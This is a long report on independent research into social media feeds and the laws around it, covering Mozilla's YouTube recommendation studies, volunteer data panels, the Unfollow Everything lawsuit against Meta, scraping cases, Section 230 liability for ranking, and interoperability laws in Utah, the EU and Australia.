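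Mozilla concluded that "the algorithm is the problem", partly because 71% of the reports were about videos that YouTube had recommended. That figure is weak evidence, because Mozilla also cites YouTube's statement that recommendations account for at least 70% of viewing time. Recommended videos would make up about the same share of reports even if they were no worse than other videos.

A fairer comparison accounts for how many videos people watched. By that measure, volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for, although people naturally regret fewer of the videos they went looking for. Subscriptions and links from other websites also lead people to extremist videos, as the title of the 2022 study mentioned above indicates.

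Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Its research assistants reviewed about a third of the reports and judged that 12.2% of the videos broke YouTube's guidelines badly enough that YouTube should remove or stop recommending them. The other reports describe real dislikes, but it is harder to say what YouTube should have done about them.

A second study, Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, answered a narrower question much better. It tested YouTube's controls for getting rid of unwanted videos in a randomized experiment with 22,722 participants. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to each video. When a participant pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the participant's group, or nothing if the participant was in the control group.

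The researchers then paired each rejected video with each video YouTube recommended afterwards, and counted the recommendation as bad if the two were too similar. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, and a machine-learning model trained on their judgements estimated the rest. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, about 23 in every 1,000 recommendations in the control group were bad. The last column of the table applies the measured reductions to that figure.

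| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented | Bad recommendations left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23 |
| "Not interested" | 11% | about 20 |
| "Dislike" | 12% | about 20 |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% | about 16 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | about 13 |

The last column is approximate because the reductions come from pairs that an early version of the model picked out as likely to be similar.

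Mozilla calls all four YouTube controls inadequate. That is hard to dispute for "Not interested". "Don't recommend channel" deserves a better rating, because it promises only to block one channel, and recommendations from the rejected channel fell from about 0.4% to 0.1%. Mozilla thinks the button sometimes fails, but it can't rule out that some participants watched the channel again after rejecting it.

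*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), an audit that used scripted accounts, came to a very different conclusion. It found that "Not interested" was clearly the most effective of the methods it tested. The likeliest explanation is that a script does only what its designers tell it to, while a person who rejects one horror clip may watch another the next day. YouTube could also have changed the button between the two studies. The scripted test is better for finding out whether the button can work, but Mozilla's is better for finding out whether it does when people use YouTube normally.

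Mozilla also tested whether an easier button would get people to give more feedback. Participants with the new button sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those without it, but a few very active people made the difference statistically insignificant. The difference became significant when Mozilla excluded everyone who had sent more than 50 pieces. That second result is less reliable, because the button may have led some people to exceed the limit.

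### Panels that keep running

Each new donation project has to recruit volunteers again, while a standing panel keeps a group of people whose data can serve many studies. For its Citizen Browser project, The Markup, a non-profit news organization, paid Americans to install an app that captured their Facebook feeds. The Markup (2021) says it found Facebook still recommending political groups after telling Congress it would stop, still promoting anti-vaccine content, and still allowing discriminatory ads. AlgorithmWatch adds that Facebook was still recommending political groups six months after promising to stop in January 2021.

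Findings like these do not require a representative sample. If Facebook says it no longer recommends political groups to anyone, a few verified screenshots of such recommendations can prove it wrong. A representative panel is needed only to estimate how many people received them.

Northeastern University runs the National Internet Observatory, a panel that started collecting data in November 2022. The observatory's *For Researchers* reports about 10,000 participants in total, of whom 2,000 to 3,000 are currently active. The panel's extension records the pages participants visit, how long they stay, and what Google and Bing show them, including ads and AI-written summaries. Researchers at other universities can apply to use the data.

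The National Internet Observatory's *Approved Projects* shows that researchers can use one panel to study many different questions. One study is measuring echo chambers by what people see rather than what they click on. Another is comparing how often different groups encounter unreliable sources. Many of the newer projects are about AI chatbots instead of feeds.

A collection this detailed could do great damage if it leaked. Researchers who use the National Internet Observatory's data must complete ethics training, have their universities sign an agreement, and analyze the data on Northeastern's secure computers. The Observatory also asks participants questions to check that they understand what they are agreeing to, according to one of its presentations.

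Commercial panels record less. *Exposed* (2025), a study of how websites track their visitors, used browsing data from panellists of the polling company YouGov. Panellists earn 2,000 points for joining and another 1,000 for completing a full month. The software records which sites they visit, on computers or phones, but not what they enter in secure forms. This is enough for a study of trackers but would be little use for studying a feed, because a record that someone opened Facebook does not include the posts Facebook showed them.

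### Who volunteers, and what goes missing

Mozilla acknowledges in its 2021 report that its data donors are probably more worried about YouTube than most users are, and that people differ in what they bother to report. It excluded two volunteers who filed 231 and 109 reports, because nobody else filed more than 65. Random assignment made the comparison between YouTube's buttons fair but did not correct for who chose to volunteer.

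Paying participants attracts people who would never join a campaign, but not people who refuse to be tracked at any price. Those who refuse may well use platforms differently from those who take part.

Judging by the Observatory's figures, at most about 30% of the people who have joined are still active. This dropout matters little for a study of a single week, but it can distort measurements of change over several years. If heavy Facebook users leave the panel sooner than others, Facebook use will seem to fall even if nobody changes their habits. Researchers can check this by following only the people who stayed for the whole period, though that group may be unusual too.

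YouGov's panellists can pause the software whenever they like, and they are most likely to do so before visiting sites they find embarrassing. This leaves gaps in the data that are harder to notice than others.

Exported files have their own gaps. YouTube lets people pause or delete their watch history, and the export then leaves out the unrecorded or deleted videos. If a family shares an account, the file mixes a child's cartoons with a parent's news. Links to videos that YouTube has since removed no longer work, so researchers may be unable to find out what those videos contained. This matters most in studies of harmful videos, which YouTube is most likely to remove.

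Platforms can also rename a field or translate it into the user's language. Filtering software that looks for the original name will find nothing, and a careless researcher may record that the volunteer watched no videos. To find such errors, researchers can ask some volunteers to run an extension for a week and then request their files, and compare the two records.

### Donation compared with an API

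Donated records and a platform's API are good for different things:

| Question | Donated records | Platform's API |
|---|---|---|
| What did this person see, and in what order? | Yes, with an extension | Rarely |
| Which political ads did the platform fail to label? | Some of them | No, if it returns only labelled ads |
| Did the company keep a promise? | Often, if one counterexample is enough | Only if it supplies the relevant data |
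| How many people saw a post? | A rough estimate at best | Yes, if the platform shares the figure |
| What did the ranking system consider and reject? | No | Usually not |
| Why did it rank one post above another? | Not from records alone | Usually not |

The fourth question is often difficult to answer with either method, because platforms tend not to share the figures. In *Facebook’s gutting of CrowdTangle*, AlgorithmWatch complains that measures such as reach, the number of people who see a post, are not public. European law now gives some researchers a right to request platforms' internal data, which could help with the last three questions.

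Records alone can't establish causes. Mao and colleagues cite RegretsReporter as an example of this limit, which is correct for Mozilla's first study. The second study added a randomized button to the same extension, so the limit comes from a study's design, not from its use of volunteers.

Researchers can also use donated records to check the API. AlgorithmWatch recalls that almost half the British ads in Facebook's Ad Library disappeared in December 2019, a few days before a general election. Researchers who relied on the library had to wait for Facebook to repair it. A fault at Facebook could not have deleted copies that volunteers had already donated, because those would have been on the researchers' own servers.

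## Unfollow Everything and American law on third-party tools

Facebook's warnings helped end or weaken several outside projects without any court ruling on whether the projects were legal. Ethan Zuckerman, who directs the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to get a ruling before releasing a browser extension. He modelled it on one that Facebook had pressured another developer into withdrawing.

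### Barclay's extension and Facebook's letters

Facebook users can "unfollow" friends, groups and pages, which removes their posts from the feed but leaves the connections in place. Users generally have to unfollow them one at a time. In 2020 Louis Barclay, a developer in Britain, spent days unfollowing everything until his feed was empty. EFF, a digital-rights group, quotes him as saying that his Facebook addiction became manageable overnight.

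Barclay then automated the job with a free extension called Unfollow Everything. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Complaint* (2024), filed for Zuckerman, the extension fetched a list of the user's friends, groups and pages and had the browser send Facebook an unfollow request for each one. Thousands of people downloaded it. Researchers at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland recruited some of them, along with people who had kept their feeds, to study how the feed affected happiness and time spent on Facebook.

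In July 2021 Facebook's lawyers sent Barclay a cease-and-desist letter saying that his extension broke Facebook's terms by automating actions such as mass unfollowing. Facebook had permanently disabled his Facebook and Instagram accounts. The lawyers gave him 48 hours to respond to their demands, which included shutting down the extension and promising never to make another tool that interacted with either platform. Barclay took the extension down, and the study ended.

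A second letter said he could ask for his accounts back if he signed an agreement never to offer anyone such software again, with damages of at least $30,000 if he broke it. He refused to sign. The agreement was much broader than the complaint about automation and would have covered even an extension that only made Facebook's text larger.

### Zuckerman's version and its built-in study

Zuckerman planned to rebuild the tool as Unfollow Everything 2.0. It would store an encrypted list of followed accounts on the user's own computer, so that the user could restore the feed later. It would also space out its requests to avoid burdening Facebook's servers. Because unfollowing changes the user's account and not just the page in the browser, the feed should be empty on the user's phone too, where the reranking extensions in the 2024 experiments could not change it.

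Users could opt into a study in which the extension would turn their feed off and on in alternate weeks. The extension would record how long they spent on Facebook and how many accounts they saw posts from, but send Zuckerman only totals, without names or posts. He expected that people without a feed would spend less time on Facebook, feel more in control, be no less satisfied, and see posts from fewer friends.

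Comparing each person's weeks with and without a feed is a good design because it doesn't require the volunteers to resemble people who never installed the extension. But participants would know whether they had a feed that week, which could affect their answers about control and satisfaction. The extension would also miss time spent on phones, as Stray's did.

Zuckerman sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, on 1 May 2024, before building the extension. He asked a federal court in California to declare it legal and to stop Meta from suing him over it.

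### The argument from Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, is best known for protecting platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Zuckerman relied on a much less famous part, Section 230(c)(2)(B), which protects people who supply the technical means to restrict access to material. His argument had three steps:

1. The law protects providers of an "interactive computer service", a term that includes makers of filtering software if the software gives several users access to a server. Zuckerman said his extension would do this when it contacted Facebook, delivered updates and collected donated data.
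2. The extension would restrict access to material, because unfollowing an account removes its posts from the feed.
3. The provider or the user must consider the material objectionable. Zuckerman said his users would object to the feed itself or to the order of its posts.

There is some precedent for this in *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), where the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, used the provision to protect an antivirus company that had blocked another company's software. EFF, which filed a brief supporting Zuckerman, pointed out that Section 230 makes it US policy to encourage technologies that "maximize user control" over the information people receive. Representative Chris Cox, one of the law's authors, had talked about technology that would let people "tailor what we see to our own tastes".

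The third step is less certain than the second. Someone who empties a feed may not object to a sister's holiday photographs. A court would have to decide whether people can find a whole feed objectionable when they like many of the posts in it. The law helps Zuckerman by letting the user decide what is objectionable, but it was written in 1996, before Facebook feeds existed.

The argument would cover some middleware better than others. Hiding a hostile post clearly restricts access to it, and moving it far down the feed, as Piccardi's extension did, probably does too. Moving a compassionate post up is harder to describe as restricting anything, while inserting a news story adds content and collecting data for a study restricts nothing. A company that competes with Facebook would face another problem, because in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019) the Ninth Circuit refused to protect filtering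 done to harm a competitor.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long written about Section 230, makes a more basic objection in *Attempt to Weaponize Section 230(c)(2)(B) Fails on Ripeness Grounds*. He says Zuckerman was trying to turn a defence against lawsuits into a right of access to Facebook. That somewhat overstates what Zuckerman requested, since he asked the court to stop Meta from suing, not from blocking the extension. But Goldman also raises a serious practical problem with this request, which is that Facebook could lose in court and then block the extension or penalize the people who used it.

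### Why the court dismissed the case

Federal courts can decide only real disputes, and a dispute that depends on too many uncertain future events is not yet "ripe". Meta argued that Zuckerman's extension was hypothetical. Its lawyers, quoted in Techdirt's *Judge To Zuckerman*, said the case depended on facts nobody could know until he had released the extension and Meta had examined how it worked.

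Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley (2024), in *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, agreed that the case was not ripe and dismissed it on 22 November. Zuckerman had only "pseudocode", a detailed plan for the software. He replied that the legal question depended on what the extension would do, not on technical details, but Corley wrote that "the dispute must be about *this* tool, not *a* tool". In most of the cases he cited, someone had at least built a prototype.

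Corley also found that Zuckerman had not shown a reasonable fear of being sued, because he and Meta had never been in contact about the extension. The letter to Barclay didn't count, since Barclay had no connection to Zuckerman. This part of the ruling is harder to accept, because Facebook had threatened the maker of a nearly identical tool and had no obvious reason to treat a second one differently.

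The dismissal was without prejudice, so Zuckerman may sue again. Corley did not decide whether Section 230(c)(2)(B) protects the extension, or whether the extension would violate Facebook's terms or anti-hacking laws. She noted that Zuckerman had not claimed that writing the code, which he expected to take about six weeks, would itself expose him to a lawsuit. He could therefore build the extension, ask Meta about it and return to court with a stronger case, although Corley did not promise that this would be enough.

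After the hearing, Ramya Krishnan, who argued the case, said in a Knight First Amendment Institute statement that she looked forward to the court considering the argument later. Goldman also doubted that the ruling would be the last word. The institute's page *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* now lists the lawsuit as concluded, so developers still have no ruling on whether a tool like this is legal.

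### Breach of terms

A platform's terms of service are a contract with its users. Meta's terms prohibit collecting data by automated means and encouraging others to break the terms. Zuckerman argued that these rules would not apply to his extension, because he would not be logged into Facebook when someone else used it, and because it only made an existing Facebook feature more convenient. The first argument gives little protection to his users, who would be logged in and could lose their accounts.

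People banned for using these tools would probably have trouble suing to get their accounts back. In October 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 protected Meta from a contract claim by a Canadian news site whose Facebook account it had cancelled. Section 230 was written partly to encourage filtering tools, but under this ruling it may also protect a platform that bans people for using them.

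A platform's terms bind people less clearly when they aren't logged in. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit a company from scraping public pages while logged out. The ruling helps people collect public posts, but it doesn't help them study or change a personal feed, which requires logging in.

Platforms can also use their terms to charge for scraping. Under terms X introduced in November 2024, anyone who accesses more than a million posts in 24 hours, or helps others do so, owes X $15,000 per million posts. A volunteer reading an ordinary feed would never come close to that limit, but a research team with thousands of volunteers might reach it if X could persuade a court to add up all the posts the volunteers had seen.

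### Anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it illegal to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. It is mainly a criminal law, but a company that has lost at least $5,000 can sue under it. Facebook's lawyers referred to this kind of claim when they told Barclay that Facebook would treat any further activity on its platforms as unauthorized access.

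The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the law concerns whether someone may enter part of a computer system, not why they do so. It compared the test to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether a written policy can close the gate or only a technical barrier such as a password.

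In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning to scraping. HiQ, an analytics company, kept collecting public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The court found that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not violate the CFAA, because those pages have no access barrier. However, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, and the company agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it. A developer who wins on the CFAA can therefore still face a large judgment for breach of contract.

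Facebook feeds are behind a password, so an older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), is more threatening to Zuckerman. Power Ventures ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place, and its users gave it permission to enter their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block it, but Power worked around the block and continued. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had sent the letter.

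Zuckerman answered that his users would access Facebook themselves, from their own computers, and that he would act only as their agent. This is a real difference from Power, which itself connected to Facebook. A court might accept the argument, particularly after *Van Buren*, because each user is entitled to see the feed and unfollow the accounts. Or it might decide that Facebook's letter had withdrawn permission for this access. Judges now face similar questions in suits over AI shopping agents.

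An extension that reorders posts already in the browser should be safer than Unfollow Everything, because it can work without requesting anything new from Facebook's servers, whereas Unfollow Everything would send them hundreds of requests. Extensions that scroll through a feed in the background to collect more posts, as Kolluri's does on X, fall in between.

California has its own anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. It can be easier for a platform to use than the federal law, because it doesn't require a $5,000 loss and it covers people who knowingly access a computer and then take, copy or use data without permission. Someone who was allowed to access the computer could still break the law by copying its data. Zuckerman argued that his extension would be legal under both laws for the same reasons, but the California law's focus on what happens to the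 data could make his optional study riskier than the unfollowing.

### Copyright

Section 230 has no effect on copyright law, so this risk would remain even if a court fully accepted Zuckerman's main argument. The risk was small for his extension, which would work with lists of accounts and did not need to save anyone's posts.

Changing how a page looks is also fairly safe legally. In *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992), the Ninth Circuit considered the Game Genie, a device that let players change Nintendo games by, for example, giving a character extra lives. The court ruled that the altered display was not an illegal new version of the game, because the device created nothing permanent. An extension that reorders a feed for one reader is similar, because the new order disappears when the reader closes the page.

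Research archives like the one Stray's team built are more exposed to copyright claims because they keep full copies of posts. Users normally own the copyright in their posts and only license them to the platform, so most possible claims belong to millions of individual users, few of whom would sue. Researchers could also argue that copying for analysis is fair use, an exception that courts judge case by case.

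### X's suits over scraping

X tested several of these legal theories in two lawsuits filed in July 2023. The first was against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had published reports about hate speech on X. X said that CCDH had broken its terms by scraping posts and had wrongly used a login to obtain data from a company that analysed posts for X's business customers. X sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising it had lost after the reports appeared.

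Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech. X had lost money because advertisers read the reports, not because CCDH had copied posts. To win damages for a critic's statements, a company normally has to sue for defamation and prove that the statements were false, which X had not tried to do. Breyer also rejected the CFAA claim because X had not described any technological harm, such as damage to its systems. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

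The ruling helps watchdogs more than it helps people who change feeds. If Unfollow Everything 2.0 became popular, Facebook would lose money because people would see fewer advertisements, and that loss would result directly from the extension rather than from anything Zuckerman said. His study of the feed would resemble CCDH's work more than the extension would.

X's second suit was against Bright Data, an Israeli company that scrapes public web pages and sells the data. Judge William Alsup dismissed it in May 2024, finding that X had not shown any real harm to its servers. He also ruled that federal copyright law overrode X's attempt to control the copying of public posts, because the posts belonged to X's users. If X could use its terms to forbid copying that copyright law allows, it would in effect be running a private copyright system.

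In November 2024 Alsup let X continue with a narrower complaint that automated requests had burdened its servers, but he did not revive its claims over copying and selling public posts. The distinction is sensible, since a flood of requests can slow a website for everyone, while copying a post doesn't stop others from reading it. But other judges don't have to follow his ruling, and a private feed contains posts that their authors never made public.

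### Who answers for a third party's ranking

A middleware company could also be sued by people harmed by posts it promoted. The closest guidance comes from a case about Facebook's own ranking. Two Rohingya women, members of a largely Muslim minority in Myanmar, sued Meta for at least $150 billion. They argued that Facebook had promoted hateful posts because such posts got more reactions, that this encouraged people to write more of them, and that it contributed to attacks on the women's villages.

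The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim on 28 April 2026 in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, in an opinion by Judge Ryan Nelson. Section 230(c)(1) prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Under the circuit's earlier decisions, recommending posts counts as publishing them, even when users didn't ask for the recommendations. The court also said that Facebook's ranking did not contribute to what made the posts unlawful, because it treated hateful posts like any others that got reactions.

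The protection covers any "provider or user" of an interactive computer service, not only the platform that stores the posts. By the same reasoning, both Facebook and an outside company that ranked its feed should be protected in the Ninth Circuit. Someone harmed by a post could still sue the person who wrote it.

This protection may not last, because all three judges thought their court had made it too broad. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, wrote that a company recommending posts acts more like a marketer or a matchmaker than a publisher. They urged the full court to reconsider, but Nelson wanted to wait for a case about a modern, personalized ranking system, since this one concerned Facebook's system from 2009. Lawyers Forster, Parker and colleagues point out that Nelson might still protect simple ranking that is not tailored to each user, while Berzon would not.

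Both concurring opinions draw on *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's ordering of posts as its own expression. On their reasoning, if ranking is the platform's own speech, it isn't information provided by somebody else, and Section 230(c)(1) doesn't cover it. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, had already accepted this argument in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking challenge. But *Moody* was about the First Amendment, and Nelson acknowledged that a company's speech under the First Amendment may not be the same as its own content under Section 230.

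If Berzon's view became law, whoever ranked a feed would probably be liable for its recommendations. Facebook would have a reason to welcome middleware, because it could argue that an outside company had made the recommendations. But starting a middleware company would become much riskier.

Services that rank by chosen values could be especially exposed. Nelson suggested that a good case for changing the rule would be one in which a platform promoted posts because of "value-laden editorial choices" rather than because users were likely to react to them. The rankers in Stray's experiment reflected choices of this kind, as does any feed designed to be constructive. The law could treat a company that tries to reduce hatred less favourably than one that maximizes clicks.

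A company that loses immunity can still win the lawsuit, because a victim would have to prove that the ranking was unlawful and caused the harm. Nelson thought the Rohingya women's product-liability claims would probably fail anyway. But a small company might not be able to afford to defend itself for that long, and the volunteers who run most Bluesky feeds, unlike Meta, cannot afford years of litigation. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company denied Section 230 immunity cannot appeal immediately. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that this will make it harder for services of every size to end such cases early.

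The women asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear their case, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. For now, the old rule still applies in that circuit. On 3 November, different Ninth Circuit judges again ruled that Section 230 covers recommendation algorithms, in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), which does not set a precedent. They did allow a claim that Meta had failed to provide an adequate way to report sex trafficking, so a company that ranks content could still be sued over other parts of its service. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in August in a separate case from Nevada, Meta asks the Supreme Court to decide how far Section 230's protection extends.

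### A safe harbor for researchers

A platform or Congress could create a safe harbor, a promise not to punish certain kinds of research, without waiting for courts to settle these questions. The Knight First Amendment Institute has campaigned for one since 2018, when it asked Facebook to change its terms to allow journalism and research in the public interest. It also supports the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would create a safe harbor.

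A draft bill that senators released in December 2021 would have protected researchers and journalists from lawsuits and prosecution for scraping public pages, collecting donated data through browser extensions, and using test accounts. To qualify, they would have had to collect the data to inform the public about a matter of public concern, use it for nothing else, take reasonable steps to protect users' privacy, and avoid placing a heavy burden on the platform. Congress has not passed the bill.

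Platforms would probably object, as Facebook did to Ad Observer, that researchers collect data about people who never agreed to take part. They can also point to Cambridge Analytica, which got its data from an academic who had presented his app as research. A law that protected anyone who claimed to be a researcher would have protected him too, at least until someone checked what he was doing.

Security is a related problem because a platform that receives thousands of automated requests cannot easily tell whether they come from a university or a thief, and a thief could claim to be doing research. Goldman worried that other people might use Zuckerman's legal arguments to defend more dangerous software, though he was not worried about Zuckerman's own ethics. He thought Zuckerman would have raised fewer difficult questions by leaving the study out of the extension.

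These are good reasons to set conditions on a safe harbor, but not to reject one. Lawmakers could require approval from an ethics board, a public description of the data collected, and an independent review of the extension's code, like Mozilla's review of Ad Observer. They could also set stricter rules for collecting friends' private posts than for collecting advertisements. Meeting these conditions would cost money, which universities could usually find more easily than small watchdog groups or independent developers.

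Even a generous safe harbor would not stop a platform from blocking an extension. Unless the law also protected researchers' accounts, Facebook could still disable them, as it did Edelson's and McCoy's. Requiring a platform to allow outside software would take a much stronger law, and the First Amendment limits such mandates.

The 2021 draft also protected only the collection of information, which left out tools that change feeds. It could have covered the Neuchâtel researchers' measurements if they met its conditions, but Facebook could still have threatened Barclay over the software that emptied his users' feeds.

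## Utah's Digital Choice Act and other interoperability mandates

An interoperability mandate is a law requiring a platform to exchange data or functions with other services. It makes platforms cooperate with outsiders, whereas a safe harbor would only stop platforms from punishing them. Utah adopted an interoperability mandate for social media, the Digital Choice Act, in March 2025, after the state's House of Representatives approved it by 64 votes to 1.

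Legislators amended the act a year later. According to the state code (Utah Legislature, *Utah Digital Choice Act*, 2025), the original version took effect on 1 July 2026 and remains in force until the amended version replaces it on 1 July 2027.

### What platforms have to share

The original bill, the Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2025), requires every social media company to build an interface that lets its users in Utah share a common set of their personal data between services they choose. Users can also let third parties read their posts and receive a notice of each new one through this interface.

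The personal data includes a user's "social graph", which covers her connections, posts, comments and reactions, and other people's responses to her posts. The social graph leaves out anything those other people have marked private. Harvard's Ash Center notes in *Utah Digital Choice Act* that Google's and Facebook's existing download tools don't include the social graph.

The interface has to use an open protocol, free of licensing fees and patent restrictions. The Ash Center's examples include ActivityPub, which Mastodon and Meta's Threads use, and Bluesky's AT Protocol. Utah's consumer protection division can approve protocols. If a company uses an approved one, the law presumes that the company offers access on fair terms unless someone proves otherwise.

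Those terms must be reasonable and not discriminate between services, though a company can charge a reasonable fee for very heavy use. This is close to the equal access that Singh wanted. The original text goes further and requires a company that builds an internal interface for its own social media services to offer other social media companies an equivalent.

Enforcement looks weak. The division has to enforce the act within its existing budget, and the fine is at most $2,500 for each violation. The act does not define a single violation. If a missing interface counts once, the fine would be negligible for Meta, but if it counts once for each of 100,000 users, the total could reach $250 million. A court can also order a company to comply, which would probably matter more than the money. But the act gives these powers to the division, so a ranking company that Facebook turned away would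 have to persuade the state to intervene.

The act also sets no minimum size for the services it covers. A small forum with user profiles seems to have the same duties as Facebook, although it has much less power and far fewer engineers.

### What changes in 2027

The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) makes the act clearer and protects privacy better, but it removes some of the access competitors would have had.

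| Subject | Now | From 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| What a user can share | A common set of personal data | That set, or any part she selects |
| Other people's responses to her posts | Part of her social graph | Not part of it |
| Other people's consent | A general rule against sharing anyone's data without consent | Also a specific rule for data in someone else's social graph |
| Internal interfaces | Competitors must get an equivalent | No such duty |
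| Speed of sharing | "Synchronous" | Continuous and in real time, with an allowance for honest technical failures |
| Copies of personal data | No deadline in the act | Within five business days |
| Accepting data from other services | No explicit rule | No company has to |

Partial transfers are a clear improvement, because someone joining a new service may want to bring her contacts but not ten years of posts. The consent rule reasonably answers Keller's objection about the cousin's photographs. Under the amended act, the cousin would have to agree before his data moved as part of someone else's social graph.

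Removing the duty to share internal interfaces is harder to judge. Companies change these interfaces often and may have good security reasons for keeping them closed. But companies also use them to give their own services an advantage, and a competitor limited to the official interface can't tell what it is missing. Because the duty lasts only until July 2027, companies have little reason to spend much on meeting it.

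The last change in the table does the most to weaken the act as a way of connecting networks. Suppose Ana leaves Facebook for a smaller service. That service can show her posts from Facebook friends who have agreed to share them, but Facebook can refuse to show those friends her replies. Facebook has a fair argument for refusing some incoming posts, since it would have to check them for spam and abuse, but the amendment lets it refuse all of them.

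### What an outside ranker could build

Under both versions of the act, companies need not provide access to "proprietary algorithms, ranking systems, or other internal operating mechanisms". They can also withhold anything they have inferred about a user. Facebook therefore doesn't have to explain why it put one post above another, or supply the scores that a reranking extension lacks.

That exemption alone would not stop a middleware company, which would bring its own ranking system. The company would still need Facebook's posts and a place on Facebook to show them, but Utah's act provides only some of the posts and no place to show them.

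Suppose Ana still uses Facebook and signs up for an outside ranking service. With her permission, the service can read her posts, her reactions and at least part of her list of connections. But her feed consists of other people's posts, and the service needs their permission too. The act also covers only users in Utah, so a friend in Nevada can't use it to make Facebook share anything. Assume Ana has 328 friends, the average in Keller's data, and 60% of them live in Utah. If 5% of her Utah friends sign up, the service gets posts from about ten people. Even if half of them signed up, it would get posts from only about 98.

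The service could combine those posts with public ones from Bluesky or Mastodon and show the result in its own app. This might appeal to a group of friends who all signed up. It would not be a reranked Facebook feed, because it would lack most of the candidate posts, including nearly all of those from strangers.

Ana's reactions may be more useful to a reranker than her friends' posts. With years of her likes and comments, a reranker could make its own predictions about what she finds engaging, and it would need only her permission if it used only her side of each exchange. She would still need a browser extension to reorder the feed, with all the limits described earlier, and the act does not protect the extension.

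The act's value for oversight depends on whether users' right to a copy of their data includes the posts a platform showed them, which is unsettled. Utah defines personal data as information that someone can reasonably link to a person, and a log of the posts Facebook showed a user might fit that definition. If so, users could donate a record of their feeds, including what they saw on their phones, without installing anything. Facebook could answer that the log is a product of its ranking system, and that the right to a copy covers only data the user "previously provided". Facebook seems more likely to win, since the act's list of what belongs in a social graph describes what people do on a platform, not what the platform shows them.

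Utah has therefore made it easier to leave a platform than to inspect or replace its ranking. That could still push platforms to improve their rankings, because companies have more reason to please users who can leave easily. The effect depends on how many people would move if they could take their connections along, and the small audiences for Bluesky's custom feeds suggest it may be limited.

### The ACCESS Act and the Digital Markets Act

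A federal law could cover users outside Utah. The ACCESS Act, a bipartisan bill, would require portability and interoperability between the major social media platforms, but the Ash Center reports that it has stalled in Congress despite several attempts.

Unlike Utah's act, the Senate version introduced in 2019 would have let users appoint an outside agent to manage their interactions, content and account settings on a platform, on the same terms as they could themselves. This would have helped Barclay, whose extension only did things its users could do by hand. An agent could have unfollowed accounts or changed a feed's settings, but the bill would not have let it replace Facebook's ranking system with its own.

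The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 competition law, applies only to large companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". Its strongest interoperability duty covers messaging. If a smaller messaging service requests it, WhatsApp and Messenger must let that service's users exchange messages with their own users, while keeping the same level of security. The duty began with messages and files sent between two people. It extends to group chats two years after a service's designation, and to voice and video calls after four.

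The messaging duty in the EU's Digital Markets Act goes further than Utah's amended act because gatekeepers must accept messages as well as send them. But private chats normally show messages in the order they arrive, so connecting two messaging services does not open a ranking system to outsiders. The law has no equivalent duty for social networks, and European lawmakers left whether to extend it to them for a later review.

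For social networks, the Digital Markets Act offers portability, which gives users and third parties they authorize free, continuous, real-time access to data the users provided or generated through their activity. "Generated" is broader than Utah's "previously provided" and should include records such as which videos someone watched. An outside ranker could learn a good deal from these records. As in Utah, though, it would not get the other posts the platform considered or be able to show its ranking in the platform's app.

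European penalties are much larger, up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, governs researchers' access to platform data.

### Australia's choice of feed

Australia has chosen a much simpler remedy. A government plan announced in September 2026, described in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*, would require platforms to ask new and existing users whether they want to see personalized recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow when they open the app. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the plan was "not about giving government control, it is about giving people control".

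The Australian Government's *Australia's Digital Duty of Care becomes law* (2026) records that Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care, the wider law containing the plan, on 25 November. No platform has to offer the choice yet. According to GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026), the law lets the communications minister decide which services must offer it and how the controls should work, and the government is consulting on those rules. The wider duty begins after a 12-month transition. The maximum penalty for breaching it is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

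The September plan lets users switch between two feeds that the platform controls, but it does not let them choose an outside ranking service. It also does not specify the order of posts in the follow-only feed, as GeekRadar points out. If the accounts someone follows publish 600 posts a day and she reads 100, a platform that ranks those posts by predicted reactions still decides which 100 she reads. A chronological feed would remove that power.

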